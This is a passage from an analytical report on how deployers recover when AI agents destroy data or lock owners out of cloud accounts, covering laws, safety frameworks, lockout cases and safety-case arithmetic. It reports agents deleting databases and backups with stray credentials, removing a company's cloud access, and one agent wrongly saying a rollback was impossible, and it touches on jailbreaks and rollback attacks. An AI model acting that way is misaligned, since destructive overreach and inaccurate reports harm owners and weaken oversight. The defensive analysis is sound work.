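NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations have procedures for recovering from unforeseen risks and include recovery in their plans for monitoring a system after release. It also recommends that they assign responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves and prepare for failures in AI systems supplied by others. It does not explain how to measure recovery or call for a restoration test. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers both measurement and testing, and an organisation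 that follows the two frameworks has most of what it needs.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for information on how to secure AI agents. Its questions included how far developers have adopted undo and rollback. The request suggests official interest in these features but does not require developers to provide them.

Guidance from Singapore and China recommends measures that prevent damage or contain it. The agent framework from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls for a person's approval at important points, including before irreversible actions, and for checks after release that the agent still works as expected. In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA recommends placing kill switches where the agent cannot tamper with them. China's standards committee TC260 similarly calls for circuit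 breakers and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems.

Anthropic and Perplexity both warned, in their responses to the US consultation, that people start approving agents' requests out of habit. If someone wrongly approves a request that damages data, the owner needs a backup to restore it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses reversibility to decide how closely to watch an agent. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for software that detects errors and stops the agent or alerts a person. The report's examples of irreversible actions include deleting or overwriting data. Assuming that deletion is irreversible is prudent when designing an alarm, but it is less helpful to the data's owner, who can still make preparations that largely determine whether a deletion can be reversed.

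In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 specialists discussed the risks of agents. They argue that a person who oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for remediation. Agents make all four harder to provide. For example, the supervisor may see only the final result, while another company holds the logs that would explain it. They want researchers to work out who has to monitor, intervene, compensate or repair at each stage of an agent's work, and when that duty passes to someone else.

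In May 2026, scientists, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the results. A similar meeting a year earlier had organised the field around assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 contributors added resilience as a fourth area of equal rank, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. One of their goals for resilience is to help institutions recover from disruptions.

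The contributors also drew up ten principles for managing agents. None is titled "recovery", but the principle of interruptibility includes the ability to reverse an agent's actions as well as to stop it. The contributors say that whoever controls the environment where the agent runs must reverse its effects there when necessary. That may be the deployer, the platform or both. In the PocketOS case, this would have pointed to Railway for the deleted volume, although responsibility could be disputed because the deployer may share it. The principles set no time limit for the reversal and don't require proof that it works.

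### What the AI companies' own frameworks cover

The best-known AI company safety frameworks offer little help to an owner who has lost a database. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, but the framework doesn't address how customers would recover from lesser damage.

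Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required "rapid remediation" before the company could release a sufficiently dangerous model. This meant finding and fixing gaps in the model's safeguards. A jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, would count as remediated once it stopped working, even if someone had already used it to do harm. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrates on detecting dangerous capabilities, protecting the model from theft and limiting misuse, and sets no targets for restoring what an agent has destroyed.

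The companies wrote their safety frameworks to deal with catastrophes, and a lost customer table is far below that threshold, so it would be unfair to call the omission of recovery negligence. A company can also offer good recovery tools without mentioning them in its framework, as Anthropic does with checkpoints in Claude Code. But people who judge a company's attitude to safety by its framework will learn nothing there about recovery.

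At least one framework for the most advanced models addresses recovery. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, argue in version 1.5 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that undo and immediate rollback should be mandatory, because the power to stop an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its effects. Google Cloud, in a review of lessons from existing agents, recommends grouping an agent's actions so that someone can reverse each group as a unit. Both recommendations rely on rollback, which is limited once an effect reaches an outside system.

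### What researchers measure

Recovery is harder to find in research on agent security. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 works from 2016 to early 2026, most of them on attacks against agents and defences. It then looked for eight measurements that a buyer or operator of an agent platform would want. One was the mean time to recovery after a successful attack, which none of the ten benchmarks in the collection measured. None measured how quickly an operator could revoke a compromised tool's permissions either.

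Chen and colleagues also compared 12 defence systems. Eleven controlled which tools an agent could use or how it used them. Only two dealt with recovery, and both did so partially:

| Property | Defence systems that address it, at least partly |
|---|---|
| Control over the use of tools | 11 of 12 |
| Keeping untrusted input apart from instructions | 6 of 12 |
| Records that an auditor can use | 4 of 12 |
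| Containing an agent while it runs | 2 of 12 |
| Recovery | 2 of 12 |
| Protecting the agent's memory | 0 of 12 |

The zero for benchmarks is partly excusable, because a benchmark that tests whether an agent obeys a malicious instruction usually runs in a simulation that researchers can reset afterwards. There is nothing to recover, and adding a recovery stage would mean building a different benchmark. But if every benchmark stops when the attack succeeds, developers have a score to improve for prevention but none for repair.

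The review has other limits. Of the 50 works, 37 were preprints, and Chen and colleagues searched for security topics, so they could easily have missed work on accidental damage. They finished in March 2026, before AgentRewind or Waghmare and Sufi's tests of undo came out. But Ding and colleagues, who searched a different field with different methods, also found little work on rollback, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one search.

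Chen and colleagues expect some failures and break-ins during normal use, so they want the people who deploy an agent to specify in advance how recovery will work. They also want buyers to judge a platform partly by whether it recovers in an acceptable time. NIST gave federal agencies similar advice in 2010, but with floods and power cuts in mind.

### Is recovery neglected?

The following comparison covers the main laws and frameworks. "Required" means that the text imposes a duty on the organisations it covers.

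| Document | Status | Recovery of damaged data | Restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Law for EU financial firms | Required | Required |
| GDPR | EU law on personal data | Required where the risk makes it appropriate | Regular tests of security measures, with no specific restoration test |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | EU law on high-risk AI systems | People must be able to reverse outputs; backup plans are optional | Absent |
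| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended for backups |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Absent |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Emphasis on approval before irreversible actions | No restoration test among the measures above |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, in the versions above | Company policy | Absent for customers' data | Absent |

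Some AI safety guidance already covers recovery. NIST recommended it for AI systems in 2023, the Singapore contributors included reversal in their principles, and a Chinese framework would make rollback mandatory. In Europe, anyone who deploys an agent in a bank already has to test restoration, and anyone who deploys one in a shop has to be able to restore personal data.

Rules and guidance written specifically for AI rarely require deployers to demonstrate that they can recover from damage. They call for the ability to stop an agent, and sometimes to reverse what it did, but the AI rules in the table set no RTO or RPO and require no restoration test. The research benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed do not measure recovery either.

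AI laws can reasonably leave backups to general rules on computer systems where those rules apply and the usual tests fit the new risk. Repeating the rules in every AI law would then add paperwork without improving recovery. The case for this is weaker for a small company outside Europe that no such rules cover, and for any company whose tests assume that data loss comes from a broken disk. A restoration test can succeed every year while the agent holds a credential that could delete the backups. To discover this, testers would have to start from the agent's permissions and check which copies it could destroy.

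## What happens when the owner is locked out of the cloud account?

To restore a backup, someone has to sign in to the account that holds it. Suppose the online shop keeps everything with one cloud provider. Its account hosts the website and database, stores the backups and controls how staff sign in. It also holds the shop's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find the website and where to deliver the shop's email. If the shop loses this account, its staff can't restore the backups or even check that they still exist. They may also stop receiving email, which is how providers usually send the link for regaining an account.

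In the thread *Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, an AWS customer described being caught in this loop. AWS had suspended the account until the customer verified their identity, but it would send the link for uploading documents only to the account's main email address. That address used a domain registered through AWS, and the domain had stopped working after the suspension, so the message bounced. AWS said it could not change the address until the suspension ended. One support agent told the customer to attach the documents to the support case, but another deleted them and insisted on the link. The customer then tried a public form and was told to sign in first. AWS had said the account would stay recoverable for up to 90 days, and the thread ends without a solution.

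An owner who has lost a password or removed their own access has to prove who they are to get back in. If the provider has suspended the account, proof of identity may not help, because the provider has to change its decision.

### Getting back into an AWS account

Every AWS account has a root user, which has complete access and is tied to the email address used to open the account. If the owner forgets the password, AWS emails a reset link to that address. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user*, an owner who has lost the mailbox should try to recover it, for instance by recreating the deleted address or setting up a catch-all, which collects mail sent to addresses that no longer exist. Both remedies require control of the email domain.

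The root user must also pass multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Owners can register up to eight MFA devices, and an owner who has lost them all can use the email address and phone number on file instead. If the phone number is lost too, AWS's *Required Documentation for MFA Removal & Email Change* (2025) calls for a notarised affidavit and a copy of a government photo ID. Anyone who wants to change the root email address must also prove their postal address, and AWS invoices don't count as proof.

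Ordinary support staff have little freedom to help. AWS tells customers that its support team can't modify credentials "under any circumstances". AWS does remove MFA for owners who send the right documents, so the rule presumably means that a support agent can't make such changes on request.

In its instructions, AWS doesn't promise how long the whole process will take. In *Locked out of root account (lost MFA + stolen phone)*, a customer whose production system was down reported in mid-2026 that the process had taken several days, mostly because of the notary and missed phone calls. After approving the documents, AWS waited another 24 hours before it removed the MFA. The account was also suspended for an unpaid bill, which the customer couldn't pay without signing in.

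Companies with several AWS accounts often group them under a management account. AWS recommends removing the root credentials from the other accounts so that there are fewer to steal. The root users of those accounts can then no longer reset their passwords, so the company depends on the management account to get back in. With the right settings, the company can also use the management account to change the other accounts' root email addresses, as AWS's *Update the root user email address* explains. If the company loses access to the management account, it also loses this way of recovering the others.

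An agent could damage these recovery routes long before anyone needs them. AWS lets any user with administrator access change the phone number on file, so an agent with that access could change it, and the owner might not notice until they needed the number to recover the account.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

A company's Google Cloud organisation depends on a "super admin" account in Google Workspace or Cloud Identity, Google's services for managing an organisation's users. If the administrator is locked out, Google first offers to send a code to their recovery phone or email address. An administrator who never set these up has to add a particular DNS record to the company's domain, which only someone who controls the domain should be able to do. The administrator can choose a new password as soon as Google finds the record, but the attempt fails if Google hasn't found it within 48 hours.

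Google's support staff can sometimes help a locked-out owner, but they ask for evidence that the person owns the organisation's data and for a DNS record, which can take up to 24 hours to become visible. If the existing administrators don't respond, an ordinary employee can become a super admin by proving control of the domain. Recovery therefore depends mainly on controlling the domain. A shop that kept its DNS records in the locked Google account would first have to move them through the company that registered the domain.

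Microsoft's most powerful account role is Global Administrator. In *Locked out of sole Global Administrator account due to MFA*, Enertech (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum how to get back in when no other administrator exists. A Microsoft moderator replied that the customer couldn't do it alone and had to phone support, which would pass the case to a Data Protection Team that checks who owns the account. The moderator supplied a script for getting past the automated phone menu and suggested opening a free trial account and filing the request from there if the call didn't produce a ticket.

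The moderator gave no time limit. In *How to contact Data Protection Team*, Drummond (2026) was still waiting five days after opening a ticket and could not reach anyone by phone. In *Recover Global Admin Microsoft account with lost MFA Access lockout*, Eckstrom (2026) asked for help on 11 March, and a moderator confirmed on 27 March that the problem was solved. People whose cases go smoothly rarely post on forums, so these waits are probably longer than usual.

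### ItBytes and its three AWS accounts

The most detailed report of an AI agent locking an owner out comes from ItBytes, a small software company, but its versions of events conflict. In the first, ItBytes' *When AI Locks You Out* (2026), an agent was trying to fix a login fault in an application. In 15 minutes it made six changes to IAM Identity Center, the AWS service through which ItBytes signed in to all three of its accounts, and never checked that the accounts were still accessible. Signing in still appeared to work, but AWS no longer issued credentials for any of the accounts.

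In June, ItBytes' *AI Guardrails Don't Work* (2026) corrected this story, which had merged two incidents. On 15 May, the agent broke the login of one application, which ItBytes repaired within 16 hours. Sign-on was working on 18 May. The full lockout came on 20 May, when the agent "removed access to all IAM and Identity Center" (IAM is AWS's system of users and permissions). The correction doesn't identify the command that removed access. An appendix to the same paper still attributes the lockout to changes made on 21 May, after it had begun.

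The extent of the loss is also unclear. ItBytes' *From Single-Cloud to Multi-Cloud* (2026) describes work done on 22 May, when fallback credentials still gave limited access to two of the three accounts. Perhaps the normal sign-on had failed for all three, and only the management account was completely inaccessible. That alone would have been serious because the management account ran the company's DNS and sign-on. The paper describes the trouble as starting when a session expired and doesn't mention any change by an agent. AWS does not appear to have commented publicly, so the claim that an agent caused the lockout comes only from ItBytes.

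On 21 May ItBytes tried to reset the root password, but the reset failed because the web company GoDaddy had released the hosting for the root email address, and nobody could read its mail. The agent did not cause this, and the reset would have failed after any lockout, including one caused by a forgetful employee. Sending a test message to the address would have revealed the problem in advance.

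ItBytes opened nine support cases with AWS in 19 hours on 24 May. It was still locked out on 9 June, and by then was using Cloudflare and Azure for disaster recovery. ItBytes calls the loss permanent, but 20 days is too short to establish that. AWS has a procedure for changing a root email address that involves notarised documents, and ItBytes does not say whether it submitted them.

The owner usually needs the provider's help only when nobody with administrator rights is left, so ItBytes's claim that identity changes have no undo is too strong.

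### A frozen account with the backups inside

An owner can also lose access to an account when the agent hasn't damaged anything. In *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026), a Google Cloud customer describes connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to Google's Gemini models as a test. After about two hours the customer lost interest and planned to delete OpenClaw the next morning. By then Google had frozen the entire account, including unrelated projects that a marketing department depended on.

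The customer accepts that the test broke Google's terms of service and objects only to Google's response. According to the post, Google gave no warning and didn't try a smaller measure first, such as blocking the one project or its access to Gemini. The customer paid for support, but the support staff said they had to wait for the appeals process. The freeze on 31 March also cut the customer off from its backups, because it had made them with Google's own tools. Six days later the account was still closed, and the post gives no outcome.

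Google may sometimes have good reason to freeze everything. A customer's careless experiment can look like a thief using stolen credentials, and a thief may have got into other projects. But the freeze also cut the company off from its own records. Once Google had confirmed who owned the account, a read-only copy of the backups would have let the marketing department resume work elsewhere while the forbidden use stayed blocked.

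Google says in its guidance on suspended projects that it answers most appeals within two business days, but several customers report longer waits. Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, had heard nothing after more than eight days. According to the reply marked as the best answer, the official figure doesn't hold for major violations. The customer in *Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026) had waited over three weeks. In *Google Cloud project suspension appeal*, a customer who had appealed three times in 19 days couldn't open a support case because the link led back to the page about the restriction.

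A successful appeal may not be enough either. *Account-level restriction persists after project reinstatement* (ai_kd, 2026) describes an account that Google restricted on 13 February. Google reinstated the customer's project on 9 March, but a separate restriction on the account still blocked all access to the project. These complaints come from dissatisfied customers, so they don't establish how often Google misses its target of two business days, but they do suggest that an owner should not base a recovery time objective (RTO) on that target.

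### Railway gets its account back in minutes

On 19 May 2026, less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, Railway lost its own cloud account for a short time. Google Cloud, which hosted part of Railway's systems, wrongly suspended it in an automated action that affected many customers. No AI agent was involved. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, published a timeline that separates the return of the account from the return of the service:

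| Time (UTC) | What had come back | Time since 22:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 22:29 | Access to the Google Cloud account | 9 minutes |
| 23:09 | First storage disk | 49 minutes |
| 23:54 | All storage disks | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 01:38 | Network traffic | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 02:55 | Railway's dashboard | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| 03:59 | Processing of customers' software updates | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 06:14 | Remaining services, with engineers still watching for problems | 7 hours 54 minutes |

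The timeline counts from 22:20, although Railway's alarms had gone off at 22:10 and its engineers had identified the suspension at 22:19. Measured from any of these times, Railway regained access to its account in under 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway could contact its account manager at Google directly, which helped. The marketing department, by contrast, had a paid support plan but could not reach anyone through it who could lift the freeze.

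The suspension had stopped Railway's machines and made its disks inaccessible, and lifting it did not bring either back. The disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately. Railway was still waiting for Google to say whether it had caused the delay in recovering the network.

The outage had also spread beyond Google. Railway ran many customers' programs on AWS and on its own hardware, and those programs kept running. But the software that directed visitors to them got its routes from a system at Google. Its saved copies of those routes began to expire at 22:35, and eventually visitors could not reach any customer's program. Railway had tested the system at Google against the loss of several machines, even with live traffic, but the tests had not covered losing the Google account that all the machines depended on.

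The recovery then caused more problems. Railway had to hold back a queue of software updates that would have overwhelmed its systems if they had all started together. GitHub, where many customers keep their code, began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, and for a while some customers couldn't log in.

Many of Railway's customers were in much the same position as if they had lost their own accounts. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that customers couldn't retrieve their database backups while the dashboard and API were down. The online shop, with its RTO of 4 hours 13 minutes, would have missed its target before it could open the dashboard if it had been a Railway customer. One business moved to Azure in an emergency. According to InfoQ, Google has not publicly explained the suspension.

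Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for a design that let one supplier's action stop everything. Railway plans to spread its databases across AWS and its own hardware, and to use Google only as a reserve.

### Two earlier losses

In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the subscription of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members. UniSuper had kept copies in two regions in case one failed, but Google deleted both because they belonged to the same subscription. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), UniSuper avoided losing its data only because it had another backup with a different provider. Even with that backup, members could not use their online accounts for about two weeks, from 29 April until 15 May.

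An AWS customer's case from 2025 resembles PocketOS more closely, since the provider said the data was gone when it wasn't. The software developer Seuros had used AWS for ten years. A client had been paying the bills, which linked the two accounts, and when the client stopped paying, AWS closed both. For 20 days, support staff told Seuros that the data had been "terminated". *AWS Restored My Account* (Seuros, 2025) recounts that an AWS employee, Tarus Balog, then read about the case on Seuros's blog and escalated it to a vice-president. AWS restored the account within about two days.

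AWS had only stopped the servers, so most of their data was intact. It had deleted the database but still held a copy made four days after everything had supposedly been destroyed. Seuros suspects that support staff either lied or couldn't see what AWS still held. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would also fit Railway's long uncertainty about PocketOS's data. The outcome depended on a blog post reaching a sympathetic employee, which is worrying.

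Seuros still lost several weeks of work. During the lockout, water destroyed the server room of a call centre that employed 60 people, and the centre asked Seuros to restore its systems. Seuros had the backups but had left the encryption keys on a server in the locked AWS account, so the backups were unusable.

### Why recovery is difficult on purpose

A thief can make the same urgent claim as a locked-out owner, that they have lost the phone and can't open the mailbox. If the provider believes the thief, it hands over the customer records and the power to delete the backups, and shuts out the real owner. For most companies this would be worse than a week without access, so providers have good reason to accept some slow recoveries to prevent thefts.

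Some official advice makes recovery harder on purpose. Google's *Allow super administrators to recover their password* recommends that organisations with several super admins stop them from resetting their own passwords, so that an administrator who forgets theirs has to ask a colleague. AWS will turn off recovery by email and phone for owners who ask. Its 24-hour wait before removing MFA presumably gives the real owner a chance to object to a thief's request. These measures suit a company with several administrators much better than someone who runs a business alone.

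However, providers could fix many of the failures in these cases without making theft easier, and still demand strong proof of ownership. AWS could send its upload link to a second address that the owner verified years earlier. Support agents could agree on which documents they accept. Providers could also let suspended customers open support cases and publish realistic waiting times.

### Preparing for a lockout

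ItBytes concluded that owners should "maintain a recovery path the AI cannot affect". The closest official guidance is to keep emergency access accounts. Microsoft recommends at least two, with full administrator rights and a different sign-in method from administrators' everyday accounts. It advises storing their security keys in fireproof safes at separate locations. It also advises exempting these accounts from rules that could block a normal sign-in, since a faulty rule may have caused the lockout. Google Cloud gives similar advice.

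Microsoft designed these emergency accounts for times when sign-in systems fail or administrators are unavailable, not for mistakes by agents. An agent with full administrator rights might delete the emergency accounts as well as the ordinary ones. Microsoft doesn't allow the last Global Administrator account in its cloud to be deleted, but an organisation that manages its users on its own servers can still disable that account there. The emergency accounts are therefore a reliable protection only if the agent can't change administrators, their sign-in methods or their contact details. These accounts are also an attractive target for thieves, and Microsoft recommends an alert every time someone uses one.

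The contact details for recovery should not depend on the account they are meant to recover. The shop could register its root email address on a domain that it manages through another company, and pay for the mailbox separately. AWS recommends a group address so that messages still get read when one person is on holiday. It also recommends that different people control the email address and the phone number, and warns against storing the root password in a tool that runs inside the same account. Seuros's experience suggests keeping encryption keys outside the account too. The agent should not have access to the recovery mailbox either, because it may be able to open a password reset link there.

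A copy of the data with another provider remains available if the main account becomes unusable or is suspended by mistake. It costs more and gives thieves a second place to steal from, but a small company may only need to copy its database and the instructions for rebuilding its servers. The credentials for the copy should be stored outside the main account, where the agent can't access them.

Microsoft advises organisations to test their emergency accounts at least every 90 days, and whenever IT staff change, by signing in and performing an administrative task. The shop could also request a root password reset to check that the email arrives, and then practise restoring its outside copy without using anything in the main account. The password reset test takes a few minutes and would have revealed that ItBytes' mailbox was dead.

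## How could recovery count as evidence in a safety case?

A practice restoration or a test of the recovery mailbox produces a dated result, which a deployer could cite in a safety case. The argument that deployers ought to do this runs as follows:

1. Some destructive errors get past prevention.
2. The harm from such an error depends on whether recovery works.
3. A deployer can rely on recovery only if someone has tested it and the agent cannot destroy it.
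4. A safety case must support whatever its claim relies on.
5. So a safety case for an agent that can make destructive errors needs evidence that recovery works.

### Do destructive errors get past prevention?

The accidents at PocketOS and Replit show that they sometimes do. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of security flaws in agent rollback, cites a survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. These figures are second-hand and don't show how serious the errors were, since the 79% would presumably include someone who only reversed an agent's change to a document's title.

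The best reason to reject the premise for a particular agent is that the agent can't delete anything. This is often true when the agent can only read a copy of the data, but to claim it, the deployer has to know about every credential the agent could find. The agent at PocketOS used a stray token, and even Crane, who had created it, didn't know it could delete volumes.

Rare errors also add up. An agent that makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks and carries out 1,000 tasks a month will make one about every ten months on average.

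### How much difference does recovery make?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the money the bank then fails to get back, times the amount owed. For an AI agent, the formula becomes:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

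The probability of at least one harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and the agent takes T steps before review, this probability is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. The blast radius includes permissions that the agent doesn't normally use, such as those granted by the token at PocketOS.

Recovery comes in through severity:

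severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = chance of detecting the damage in time × chance of repairing it once detected

Suppose an online shop notices 80% of its agent's accidental deletions in time and can repair 95% of those. Then ψ is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the shop recovers from about three in four of them. A restoration drill that starts when an engineer receives a ticket would measure only the 95% repair rate, because it assumes someone has already noticed the deletion.

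Nagaraj and Lee describe three levers for reducing the harm. Review blocks some harmful actions before they happen. Reversibility makes repair more likely and limits how far the damage reaches. Prevention makes a class of action impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. One lever can't simply replace another, because an hour of a reviewer's time doesn't create a backup. Review also has diminishing returns. In a simulation, adding review when there was almost none reduced the loss in a bad case (the 99th percentile) by $4,056 per unit of review, compared with $589 per unit near the limit of what review could do. The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters, but it is plausible. A company that already checks most of what its agent does may get more from improving its backups than from adding review.

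### A worked example

Suppose the shop's agent makes 0.1 destructive errors a month. An error costs $5,000 if the staff can restore the data and $2 million if they can't. When restoration works half the time, the expected monthly loss is

0.1 × (0.5 × $5,000 + 0.5 × $2,000,000) = $100,250.

The table compares this with three other situations. The last column assumes that errors happen independently and at a steady rate.

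| Situation | Expected monthly loss | Chance of at least one $2 million loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration works 50% of the time | $100,250 | 45% |
| The same, with half as many errors | $50,125 | 26% |
| Restoration works 95% of the time | $10,475 | 6% |
| Restoration works 95% of the time, but 30% of errors also destroy the backups | About $67,300 | 33% |

Better restoration helps far more here than halving errors. The shop would have to prevent about 90% of the errors to get the same benefit without better restoration.

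This result depends on the large gap between $5,000 and $2 million. If an unrecovered loss cost only $20,000, better restoration would reduce the expected loss from $1,250 to $575 a month, and halving the errors would reduce it to $625. The two measures would be about equally effective, so the cheaper one would be the sensible choice. The premise that harm depends on recovery is true of nearly any deletion, but how much it matters depends on what the agent can delete.

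Expected loss can also mislead. A loss of $10,475 a month sounds bearable, but in most months the shop would lose nothing, and in a very bad month it would lose $2 million. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the shop, its managers should care more about the 6% chance than about the average. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point when they describe a safety case mathematically, as the set of outcomes an institution will accept. They set a separate limit on each kind of harm, such as lost money or exposed data, and apply it to the average of the worst cases instead of the average of all cases.

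### When the same error destroys the backups

The table's last row has the same restoration rate as the row above it but more than six times the expected loss. When 30% of errors also destroy the backups, the overall chance of restoration falls to 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%.

When the factors in the formula get worse together, multiplying their averages gives too low an answer. Bankers call this kind of problem wrong-way risk. Nagaraj and Lee simulate an attack that makes an agent more likely to do harm, widens its blast radius and reduces the chance of recovery from 85% to 25%. The true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. The factors can also get worse together without an attacker, as at PocketOS, where a single mistaken command deleted both the database and its ordinary backups.

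Because of wrong-way risk, the shop should move its backups out of the agent's reach before it works on its restoration procedure. Moving the backups alone would cut the expected loss from about $67,300 to $10,475, while perfecting the procedure alone would cut it only to $60,350.

### Would good recovery make deployers careless?

With restoration at 95% instead of 50%, the shop loses about a tenth as much per error on average. The shop could let its agent make nearly one destructive error a month and expect to lose no more than before. A manager who wants faster work might then drop the approval step, with the safety case as part of the justification.

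Removing an approval step can be reasonable if the action really is easy to undo, because asking a person to approve it every time wastes effort, and people who approve too many requests stop reading them. But the same step may also stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger, which a backup can't undo. The shop's $5,000 figure also leaves out the harm to customers who can't log in for an afternoon.

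Good backups may make deployers careless, though research on agents does not seem to have settled whether they do. The best safeguard is to relax review only for the actions that the recovery evidence covers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes a similar recommendation: the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand, and where recovery is impossible, the deployer should say so publicly. A safety case could also limit the error rate, so that a deployer whose agent began making one destructive error a month would have to reopen the case even if staff had repaired every error.

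### When can a deployer rely on recovery?

Untested recovery sometimes works. Lemkin restored the Replit database with a rollback that the agent had said was impossible, and PocketOS got its data back from a copy it didn't know existed. But both owners were lucky, and neither could have promised a customer beforehand that the data was recoverable, so a deployer can't count on untested recovery in advance.

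Some kinds of recovery also have to be prepared before an accident. Ding and colleagues point out that software can reverse an action's effects only if something recorded the necessary details when the agent acted. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, not just an informal instruction to bring back an old prompt. Restoring such an agent may require its earlier configuration, the matching versions of its tools, and a way to convert its stored memory back to an older format. Someone who has saved only the prompt may not discover this until the restoration fails.

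### How many drills are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to claim that restoration works at least 95% of the time, and wants to be 95% confident of this. It runs drills and every one succeeds. If the true success rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 drills and 4.8% for 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A lower true rate would make such a run even less likely. So the shop needs 59 independent drills without a failure. If one drill fails, the shop needs 93 drills in total. To claim 99%, it would need 299 drills without a failure.

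Few companies have run 59 drills. Ten successes in a row support only the claim that recovery works at least 74% of the time, and at that rate the shop's expected loss would be about $52,000 a month. A company that practises once a month would need almost five years to complete 59 drills, and its systems would have changed several times by then. An automated restoration every night would reach 59 in two months. At 2 hours 47 minutes each, 59 restorations of the shop's database would take about 164 hours, which is practical only if nobody has to watch them.

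A small shop that can't run 59 tests shouldn't claim 95% after one success, but it can make a weaker claim or use other evidence as well. For example, the restore command of a widely used database has a long record with other customers, and an engineer can inspect the lock on a backup vault without repeatedly trying to break it.

The drills also have to be independent. If the same engineer restores the same copy 59 times in one night, that is closer to one test than to 59. The shop should vary the backup, the kind of damage and the person doing the work, and include someone who didn't write the instructions.

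### False assurance

A recovery plan can give false assurance, as the Nimrod's safety case did, and so can a long series of successful drills. This objection is more serious than a charge of carelessness, because a drill can succeed in several ways even when real recovery would fail.

Drills may be too easy because engineers usually run them on a quiet system, with the right people awake and the backups present. If 30% of real errors destroy the backups, a team could recover in 95% of drills but only 66.5% of real errors, and more drills of the same kind would never reveal the gap. A simulation in the study of self-modifying agents illustrates the general problem. When the evaluator was much too optimistic, a naive rule for accepting updates led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, and increasing the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference.

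A restoration can also look successful when it used the wrong saved state, as in Zhang and Liu's example of a saved document that had failed a required check. In a worse example from *Safe to Resume?*, an agent scans a code repository after a clean-up has removed malicious material. If a rollback then restores the old files but keeps the agent's memory of the scan, the agent may release the malicious code as verified.

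Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about safety cases that are consistent only because their writers left out awkward facts. One check they suggest is whether a case is consistent only because it draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. For example, ItBytes could have written a consistent recovery claim about its AWS accounts by treating the mailbox for password resets as outside the system.

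They also removed an assumption from their draft safety case because no measurement could have shown it to be false, explaining that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The claim "we have backups" has the same weakness. "We can restore the orders table by midnight" is much more useful because a test could show it to be false.

Barrett and colleagues give no weight to material that an agent has written about its own work until someone has confirmed it independently. For recovery, this would mean a deployer can't cite an unconfirmed drill report written by the agent whose damage the drill covers. The same caution should apply if the agent wrote the restoration script.

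These problems are good reasons to distrust plans and easy drills, but weaker reasons to leave recovery out of the safety case, because readers may then assume that the backups work.

### Does every safety case rely on recovery?

A safety case must support what its claim relies on. People disagree about which claims rely on recovery, but some don't. For example, an agent that can only read a copy of the data doesn't need a restoration test for the original, and neither does an agent that works in a scratch folder with disposable contents.

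A safety case based on comparison is harder to handle. Lee and colleagues note that because there is no agreed standard to test an AI system against, developers often argue that it is no worse than whatever it replaces. The shop might argue that its agent deletes tables no more often than its human administrators did, and that the backups haven't changed. It could then conclude that if the administrators were safe enough, the agent is too, without having to address recovery.

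But the old arrangement was acceptable partly because the staff could restore what an administrator deleted. The comparison therefore works only if the backups would survive the agent's mistakes as well as they survived the administrators'. An agent might use credentials that no administrator would think of using, or delete a database and its backups before a colleague can object. The shop would need some evidence that its backups would survive such mistakes, even if it doesn't need 59 drills.

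A safety case needs evidence of recovery if the agent could plausibly cause a loss that would be unacceptable without recovery. This applies to most agents that can change production data, but not to every AI agent.

### Recovery in published safety cases

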